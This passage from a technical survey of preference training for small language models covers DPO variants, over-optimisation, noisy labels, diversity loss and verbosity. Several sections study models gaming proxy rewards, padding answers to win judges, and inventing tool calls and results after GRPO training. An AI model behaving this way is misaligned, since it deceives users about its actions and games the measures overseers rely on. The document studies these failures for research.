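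Transfer within mathematics is less consistent. The eight-strategy method of Mohsin and colleagues raised the distilled DeepSeek model's score by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH-500, though the model had not trained on either. The same method lowered the weaker Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by 0.7 points. Several small models also scored slightly lower on U-MATH, a university-level test on which none scored above 9%.

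Training for reasoning can also have unwanted effects on other tasks. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. The word problems in GSM8K don't involve tools, which are programs a model can call, for example to look up the current time. After this training, the model was more likely to invent tools.

### Training a model not to invent tool calls

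To measure this, Yin and colleagues wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. The model should admit that it can't help. In one version it had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. An LLM judge counted the answers that made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

A later experiment tested whether DPO could repair a version of the model that GRPO had trained to reason before calling tools. The DPO data contained two kinds of pair. When the tool was missing, the chosen answer stated this and the rejected answer contained an invented call and result. When the tool was available, the chosen answer used it and the rejected answer was a refusal. Without the second kind, a model could satisfy every pair by always refusing.

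| Model | False calls, no tool | False calls, irrelevant tool | Reward on real tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After GRPO with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO worked far better than an instruction, but it removed 0.11 of the 0.23 points of reward that GRPO had added, and the model still made more false calls than the original Qwen. Linear interpolation between the original and GRPO models gives an estimated false-call rate of about 64% when no tool is available, for a model with DPO's reward of 0.34. DPO's rate of 55.8% is therefore only somewhat better than undoing half of the GRPO training would give.

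The lower rate therefore shows that the model abstained more readily, and the fall in reward suggests that it also abstained when it should have used a tool, or used tools less well. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, but one DPO run on one model is too little evidence for that. A larger share of training pairs in which the tool is available might have preserved more of the reward, which a developer could test by changing only the data mix.

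## Experiments on over-optimisation

A model can keep improving on its training objective while its answers get worse. Researchers first measured this in classical RLHF, where the policy can learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked that model's score alongside the gold score. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

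Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. At twice that distance 61% of the peak gain remains, and at about 2.7 times that distance none does.

Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. Policy size mattered much less, since the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

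### Why DPO has the same problem

DPO's implicit reward is fitted to limited data, just as a separate reward model would be, and many policies can fit the same data equally well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. Suppose a reply about bread can be plain, gushing or curt, and the reference model writes each a third of the time. One annotator prefers the plain reply to the gushing one, another prefers the reverse, and no pair contains the curt reply.

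| Policy | Plain | Gushing | Curt | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.693 |
| Never curt | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Nearly always curt | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.693 |

All three policies minimise the loss, so training on these two pairs alone would not change the model. But in a real run, thousands of other pairs change the same weights and can push the model towards curt replies without raising the loss on these two.

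Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair. DPO and two related losses all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the amount varied between repeated DPO runs.

### The experiments on Pythia

Their main experiment used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained the models on 92,000 preference pairs for one epoch, using three losses and seven values of beta. A low beta gives the model a wide KL budget, so it can move far from the reference model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

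The losses differ in what they do once the margin $m$ is large.

| Loss | Formula | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |

DPO always rewards a larger margin, SLiC stops pushing at 1, and IPO pushes the margin back down if it goes beyond 1.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with wide KL budgets did best after only a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs. At 128 pairs per batch, this is around 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The researchers tested only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

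The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did at the same settings, and it started to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, but in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a small policy also has the weakness of a small reward model.

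IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimised less than DPO. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss stops favouring a larger margin once the margin reaches 1, so DPO's lack of such a limit can't be the whole explanation for over-optimisation.

The law from classical RLHF also fitted these results when the win rate replaced the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports a rise and fall in the win rate but not this particular formula.

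The training statistics predicted quality poorly. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to either the loss or the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. In these runs, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell during training, and the win rate rose at first and declined only once the fall became large.

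Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single checkpoint. A smaller test on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with dialogue data showed the same rise and fall. Penalising length did not remove this pattern, as the next section discusses.

### When one answer always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, had already argued that DPO's KL penalty can fail to keep the trained model close to the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% takes the same increase in reward gap as raising it from 50% to 91%, and no finite gap reaches 100%.

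Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that the reference model writes equally often, and 80% of people prefer the first. The true reward gap is then log 4, or 1.39, and the best policy depends on beta. But if the dataset has only one label, favouring the first answer, the best policy under the DPO loss never writes the second, whatever the value of beta.

The table shows how often the best policy writes the first answer.

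| Beta | DPO, 80% wins in the data | DPO, 100% wins in the data | IPO, 100% wins in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 100% | 99.3% |

Classical RLHF trains on the same preference labels, but in practice its reward model never reaches an infinite reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, because developers regularise it and stop training early. The underfitted rewards keep the policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

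The argument applies to the end point of training, which a real run never reaches. At a beta of 10, the weight on the pair drops below 0.01 once the policy writes the first answer 61% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the same drop takes a shift of 46 points in log-probability. Beta therefore restrains a short run, and it clearly affected the final KL divergence in the Pythia experiments. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran their toy examples for 18,000 steps with Adam, which enlarges small gradients, and beta had no effect on DPO there, as the theory predicts.

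### IPO's finite target

IPO maximises the preference probability itself instead of its log-odds, so a certain win is worth only twice as much as an even chance. Let $h$ be the margin divided by beta, that is, the change in the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. The loss on one pair is, up to a constant factor,

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1, this target is the 5 points mentioned earlier. In the two-answer example, it gives the first answer odds of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, which is the 99.3% in the table. Rafailov and colleagues used a formula in the Pythia experiments that sets the target at $1/\beta$, which is twice as large, so developers should check which version a library uses before copying a value of beta.

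When each pair has only one label, IPO's finite target is the same for a slight preference as for an overwhelming one. Like DPO, IPO also leaves answers outside the data unconstrained. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the pairs never include one of three possible answers, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss, because it fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the other two. Their experiments used three or four possible answers and no language model, so the Pythia runs are better evidence that IPO helps in practice.

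### Why DPO's restraint weakens during training

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline on the more recent Llama 3.2 3B. At a beta of 0.01, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data, then got worse for the rest of the two epochs. Adding a likelihood term or a length penalty did not prevent this.

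Their explanation starts from the DPO loss near the beginning of training, where it is approximately

$$0.693-\frac{\beta h}{2}+\frac{\beta^2h^2}{8}$$

The middle term widens the gap between the two answers, and the last term limits it. If the answers come from the current policy, the last term has the same effect on average as a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, however, it increasingly restrains the policy on answers the policy no longer generates rather than on those it does.

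Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by how much more or less likely the policy now makes the two answers together. In the worked example, the chosen answer gained 2 points and the rejected one lost 10, so the weight would be $e^{-8}$, or 0.0003, and the pair would almost drop out of training. The method also caps large weights. (The printed formula takes a maximum where the description calls for a minimum.)

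On summaries, IS-DPO's KL divergence stopped growing at about 30, and its performance did not decline. At a more usual setting, with a beta of 0.05 and one epoch on dialogue data, IS-DPO raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0%. Its main benefit is probably protection against a beta that is too low, which a developer could also get by raising beta or stopping training earlier.

### Repeated epochs

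*LookAlike* (2025), which generates plausible wrong answers for multiple-choice mathematics questions, also reports over-optimisation, with examples of the generated errors getting worse over three epochs of DPO. To counter this, it alternates DPO with SFT and rebuilds the preference pairs from the current model after every epoch. The SFT steps pull the model back towards real examples, while the new pairs keep the data close to what the model writes.

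Training for three epochs does not always cause over-optimisation. The legal model mentioned earlier did best after three passes over 2,540 pairs, or about 7,600 comparisons, which is only a third of the number the Pythia models had been trained on when they performed best. The two projects used different learning rates and tasks, so neither number is a general limit, but the number of epochs is a poor guide to when to stop because the length of an epoch depends on the size of the dataset.

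New data also helps more than repeating the same data. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one, the gold score did not change, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially. Olmo 3's developers tuned both the number of preference pairs and the stopping point, as the section on released models describes.

### Noisy labels

A wrong label makes a lower loss misleading more directly, because fitting the pair means learning the worse answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reversed a random share of the labels on 19,852 pairs and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for two epochs, with beta at 0.01. A reward model then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

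Luo and colleagues tested four corrections for wrong labels. cDPO assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong and softens them all by the same amount, while rDPO uses that probability to subtract the average effect of wrong labels. The other two adjust the loss for each pair according to its margin. PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) mixes the ordinary loss with a reversed loss and one that shrinks the margin. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, keeps full weight on pairs whose margin agrees with the label and lowers the weight on pairs whose margin clearly contradicts it.

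| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO's win rate fell steadily as more labels were reversed, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO held theirs even with 30% reversed. But they probably didn't do so by finding the wrong labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the reversed pairs, and with 10% reversed, roughly three quarters of its flags were on correctly labelled pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed. They may work mainly by limiting how hard the model trains on any pair, which would help at such a low beta.

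There is also a limit to what any method could find. Luo and colleagues show that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible guess from one annotation is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|g|})$, where $g$ is the true reward gap, or 27% for a gap of 1. A second annotation on doubtful pairs may therefore help more than a better loss function.

cDPO did worse than plain DPO here, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found cDPO and rDPO moderately resilient to reversed labels and plain DPO among the most sensitive methods. In that study, the chance of a reversed label depended on the pair, so the kind of noise may affect which correction helps.

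### Loss of diversity

Over-optimisation can also make a model's answers too similar. The best policy for a given reward already heavily favours the most popular answer, as in the earlier example where a 60% preference for plain answers became a 98% share.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity across the training stages of two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: Think, which writes a chain of thought before answering, and Instruct, which does not. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

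| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, but Think had little diversity left after SFT on text from only two teacher models. Instruct and Think also used different DPO data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point. On GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, however, DPO slightly raised Instruct's diversity.

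In story writing, the finished Think model used more varied phrases than the base model, but its stories became much more alike in meaning, so variety in wording is a poor measure of this loss. Its stories still beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. A judge that reads one story at a time would not detect its similarity to the other 15.

Some of the loss of diversity is welcome because it comes from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following test. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models repeat themselves more among their good answers, but produce so many more good answers that the number of distinct ones rises.

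A developer can also choose pairs to protect diversity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO produced few unique words and used some far more than others, so its method selects pairs for variety as well as quality. A persona should keep a consistent manner while varying its content, so a developer could ask for ten stories and check whether they share a plot. For reasoning, diversity matters most if reinforcement learning comes next, because a model that always makes the same mistake produces no correct attempts to learn from.

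### What to monitor during a run

Stopping when the held-out DPO loss is lowest doesn't solve over-optimisation. In the DPO runs in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), this rule picked a suboptimal checkpoint because higher held-out loss went with better win rates. With a small model, a developer can instead save checkpoints and test their outputs. The paper's conclusion that early stopping is not an option is therefore too pessimistic for small models, since it assumes that nobody can monitor the win rate during training.

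| Measure | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out win rate | An LLM judge compares each checkpoint's answers with the SFT model's | It stalls or falls while the margin grows |
| KL divergence | On the checkpoint's own answers, average the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's | It climbs without a gain in win rate |
| Log-probabilities of both answers | Score held-out pairs and plot the chosen and rejected answers separately | The chosen answer falls steeply along with the rejected one |
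| Unrelated benchmarks | Test skills that the pairs do not cover, before and after training | A fall larger than the sampling error |

Three epochs over 2,540 pairs take about 240 updates, so saving every 30 updates gives eight checkpoints. With 256 prompts and 300-token answers, testing all eight requires generating about 600,000 tokens, roughly 5% of what the online DPO example needed for one pass. If quality peaks before the first checkpoint, the developer should repeat the run with a lower learning rate or save more often at the start.

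The answers generated for the win rate can also be used to estimate the KL divergence, which is most useful for comparing checkpoints within one run. Gao and colleagues found that, for a similar gain, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than picking the best of several samples did. A safe level of divergence for one method may therefore not be safe for another.

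With 256 comparisons, two checkpoints whose win rates differ by a few points may be equally good, and the highest of eight scores is probably partly luck. A developer should therefore retest the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, preferably with a different judge from the one that labelled the preference pairs. If the same judge does both, the model may have learned that judge's preferences, which would inflate its win rate.

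Tracking one unrelated benchmark isn't enough. Mathematics scores alone would not have shown the drop in instruction following that Fang and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B.

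## Experiments on verbosity

DPO often makes a model's answers longer without making them better. This can happen because the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, the loss adds up log-probabilities over tokens, or judges reward length.

### Data, loss and judge

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that if the chosen answers are usually longer, every update pushes the model slightly towards longer answers. The difference in the data need not be large. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, training on pairs where the chosen answer had three bold headings and the rejected answer had two led the model to write 81 bold headings.

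The loss can enlarge the effect because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token in a chosen answer by 0.02, the answer's log-probability rises by 2 over 100 tokens and by 8 over 400. At a beta of 0.1, the margin grows by 0.2 for the short answer and by 0.8 for the long one, so the same change per token reduces the loss much more for the long answer. The sum has the opposite effect when the rejected answer is long, so its overall effect depends on the data.

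If the judge that labels the preference pairs favors long answers, the dataset fills with long chosen answers, and when a similar judge scores the trained model, the extra length looks like an improvement. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when its instructions did not mention conciseness.

### Answers that outgrow the data

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured verbosity in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. In the dialogue dataset, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In the summary dataset, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, far beyond the typical length of either the chosen or the rejected answers. Lower values of beta gave longer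 answers.

To find out why, Park and colleagues treated the trained policy as a reward model. Its implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers the policy had written. They conclude that the length bias appears mainly on answers unlike those in the training data, much as a classical reward model fails on unfamiliar text.

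But part of that correlation would appear in any trained policy. A policy on average assigns higher log-probabilities to its own answers than the reference model does. If the difference is 0.03 per token, it adds up to 3 over a 100-token answer and 12 over a 400-token answer, even if training had nothing to do with length. The doubling of answer length is therefore better evidence than the 30–46% figure.

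### A penalty on length

Their remedy, usually called R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and gives this loss on one pair, where $m$ is the margin and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha|y_c|-\alpha|y_r|\big)$$

Despite its plus sign, the term for the chosen answer's length acts as a penalty by changing the weight on the pair. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the value inside the sigmoid starts at 1 instead of 0. The pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.27, as if length had already explained part of the win. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

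The length penalty kept answers close to their length before DPO. At the same beta, it made no significant difference to win rates, which rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries. The often-quoted gain of up to 20% comes from comparing a penalised model trained with a low beta to an ordinary DPO model trained with a beta of 0.5. Their answers were about the same length, but the penalised model's win rate was close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The penalised model had moved much further from the reference model, so the gain shows that a developer can use a lower beta without getting longer answers.

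Length may also explain why DPO often peaks early. On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate never improved after that. The run with a length penalty kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO first learns to write longer answers, because that is easy, and then fails to learn harder things. But in the later Pythia experiments on over-optimisation, win rates rose and then fell even with a length penalty, so verbosity is at most part of that problem.

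Copying $\alpha$ from the paper is risky because the paper gives the value for summaries as 0.05 in one place and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another. The penalty is also stronger than it looks, because it is divided by $\beta$ in the formula for the optimal policy. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, 100 extra tokens cut an answer's odds by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### Discounting the extra tokens

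Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed LD-DPO, which reduces the weight of the longer answer's extra tokens in the loss. If the shorter answer has 100 tokens, the first 100 tokens of the longer one count in full. LD-DPO multiplies the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in R-DPO). In the earlier example of a 400-token chosen answer, a gain of 0.02 per token adds 8 under DPO. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 it adds 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, and with $\alpha$ at 0 it adds 2.

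On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, six models trained on UltraFeedback wrote answers 8% to 39% shorter with LD-DPO than with DPO (the paper's abstract rounds this to 10–40%). Their length-corrected win rates also rose, for example from 40.2% to 44.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct and from 35.6% to 40.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 Instruct. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ but only one setting for each competing length method.

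Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They show that the DPO loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer, normally the longer one, and conclude that DPO favours long chosen answers. But training updates the model's parameters, and the extra sensitivity cancels in the gradient for those parameters, which gives the log-probabilities of both answers the same weight. A long answer has more influence only because its log-probability is a sum of more terms.

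They also blame long chosen answers more than long rejected ones, but their experiment on Llama 3 does not support this. Discounting only the chosen answers shortened the output by 41 tokens, discounting only the rejected answers by 42, and discounting both by 85. When the rejected answer is long, DPO can probably widen the margin easily by making its many extra tokens less likely, and then learns little from the short answer that people preferred.

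### Averaging instead of summing

SimPO removes the sum altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens and leave out the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

A gain of 0.02 per token now counts the same at any length. The constant $\gamma$ is a target that the difference should exceed. Because averages are much smaller than sums, $\beta$ is larger than in DPO. It is usually between 2 and 2.5, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

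The averaging is essential to SimPO. Without it, the length-corrected win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. DPO does not necessarily have the same fault, because a long answer has a low log-probability under both the trained model and the reference model, and the ratio cancels most of that. Meng and colleagues measured how strongly a model's average log-probability per token rose with the length of the answer. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

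Despite this difference, DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, DPO lengthened the same model's answers by a fifth, from 326 to 393 tokens. The main difference was the data. Meng and colleagues had the model write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst, while Liu and colleagues used the dataset's original answers from other models. Two answers from one model probably differ less in length. The ranking model may also have been less influenced by length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy data, but it suggests that changing the pairs can limit length as effectively as changing the loss.

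### A learned correction

In *BA-DPO*, the newest test on small models, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and, with LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 human annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time.

Their method adds a number $\theta$ to the margin when only the chosen answer is long in this sense, subtracts it when only the rejected answer is long, and learns $\theta$ along with the policy. For the smaller model, $\theta$ settled at about 0.8. A pair then starts with a weight of 0.31 if only the chosen answer is long, and 0.69 if only the rejected answer is long. The method resembles R-DPO, but the correction does not keep growing with the difference in length, and the developer does not have to guess its size.

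The table gives the average answer length in tokens from both sets of experiments. Another method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens sampled from the two answers.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2 7B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5 0.5B, MultiPref | Llama 3.1 8B, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 326 | 373 | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 393 | 437 | 385 | 378 |
| R-DPO | 318 | 365 | 311 | 317 |
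| SamPO | 368 | 399 | 421 | 383 |
| SimPO | 374 | 430 | – | – |
| LD-DPO | 308 | 356 | – | – |
| BA-DPO | – | – | 341 | 344 |

R-DPO reliably shortened answers, while SamPO's were longer than DPO's on MultiPref. BA-DPO removed only about half of the increase in length. Because shorter answers are not always better, Ferrara and colleagues also checked how well each policy's implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices on held-out pairs. DPO's reward was more accurate on pairs with a clear difference in length than on other pairs, by 13 percentage points for the smaller model, which indicates that it relied on length. BA-DPO brought this gap close to zero. R-DPO made it negative, so it had probably overcorrected. These R-DPO results used an $\alpha$ of 0.005; at the published value of 0.02, the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens.

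### Length-controlled win rates

Asking for long answers is enough to raise a model's score on many benchmarks. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared one version of GPT-4 against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

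$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(q+\phi\tanh(\Delta/s)+d\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's quality, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The fitted parameter $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's preference for this model. The length-controlled win rate is the formula's prediction when $\Delta$ is zero. If $q$ is 0.3, $\phi$ is 1, $d$ is 0, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted raw win rate is 74% and the length-controlled win rate is 57%.

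With the correction, GPT-4's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with the model ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An older version of GPT-4 still scored 21.6% when concise and 33.8% when verbose, though some of that gap may reflect better answers, since a detailed answer can be more useful.

The correction covers only length, though Dubois and colleagues mention that judges also favour lists and text from their own model family. The correction can also be gamed. Cutting most of GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters raised its score from 3.7% to 12.2%, even with a safeguard in the regression. Above all, the correction estimates which answer would win at equal length, which is not quite what a user wants to know. It doesn't penalize an assistant that always writes three paragraphs where one would do. A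 developer should therefore report the average length beside the corrected win rate.

Other benchmarks do not correct for length. Meng and colleagues found that CPO, another relative of DPO, produced answers about 50% longer than SimPO's. With Mistral Instruct, CPO scored below SimPO on the length-controlled measure (23.8% against 32.1%) but above it on Arena-Hard, which had no length penalty (22.6% against 21.0%).

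Automatic scorers differ in whether they favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. An older model chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them chose it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. Correcting these newer models for a bias towards length would make them worse. A developer can test a scorer for length bias by padding a hundred good answers without adding content, then counting how often the scorer prefers the padded version.

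### When length does useful work

Preference labels cannot determine how long an answer should be. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every annotator is equally biased towards long answers, the votes look the same as if length really made answers better, so someone has to decide which explanation is right. For the baking assistant, "Happy baking!" is padding, but explaining how to tell whether yeast is still alive might be worth twenty more words.

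The LD-DPO experiments suggest that the extra text in longer answers often contains something useful. Llama 3 Instruct did best with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and worse at 0, where the loss ignores any text beyond the shorter answer's length.

In arithmetic, the extra tokens can contain everything a pair is meant to teach. In the pair for 48 + 37 + 26, the correct solution is longer because it includes the carried 2. If each word, number and sign counts as one token, the correct solution has 35 tokens and the wrong one has 26. LD-DPO would discount the last nine tokens of the correct solution, which are "2 + 2 = 11. The sum is 111." R-DPO with $\alpha$ at 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues used, would cut the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.39.

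Even so, LD-DPO did not hurt math performance. It scored 1.1 to 1.5 points above DPO on GSM8K in all four tests with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Each difference is about the size of the sampling error, but all four favor LD-DPO. Liu and colleagues describe this as better reasoning, but they trained on general chat data and did not measure the length of the chains of thought. The result therefore does not show that shorter reasoning is better, or that the discount is safe for pairs that teach arithmetic.

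Shortening answers can also remove caution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the model expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor trivia accuracy changed. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models may already score lower. DPO may behave differently from GRPO, but R-DPO showed a similar shift in the MultiPref experiment. When its answers collapsed to 138 tokens, 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO.

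A preference for short replies could also affect a persona by favouring flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined eight models' replies to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies siding with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Their GRPO run showed no significant change in flattery, but a developer who wants a brief and honest assistant should still test for it.

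### Choosing a remedy

Changing the preference pairs is the best place to start, because it works with any loss and adds no new setting. A developer can sample both answers from the small model, then select pairs so that the longer answer is preferred about half the time. For arithmetic, eight sampled solutions will often include a right and a wrong one of similar length. This method discards some data, and it does not help with types of questions where good answers need more words.

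If the dataset is fixed, changing the loss can address verbosity without discarding any preference pairs. R-DPO is the simplest to add, but it needs a small sweep of $\alpha$, starting well below 0.01. BA-DPO avoids the sweep and is less likely to overcorrect, though only its inventors have tested it. LD-DPO has the best reported win rates for chat. SimPO is a poor choice if the only aim is shorter answers, because its answers were almost as long as DPO's in the direct comparison.

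A better judge helps most when it labels the preference pairs used for training. Correcting the scores after training makes the comparison fairer but leaves the model as verbose as before. None of these remedies guarantees that a small model will end its response. Failing to stop is a separate fault, which the section on released models covers.

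## Training reports and weights of released small models

In 2023 Hugging Face released Zephyr 7B, which it trained from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Zephyr scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, and helped make DPO a standard step in training small open models.

Some later developers have published scores after every stage of training. These scores show what DPO added in a full recipe with much larger SFT and reinforcement learning stages, though the developers did not design the training runs as experiments.

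### Olmo 3: using answers that no longer helped as examples

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in 2025 with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the post-training of the model's two 7-billion-parameter versions, Think (which writes out a chain of thought) and Instruct (which does not).

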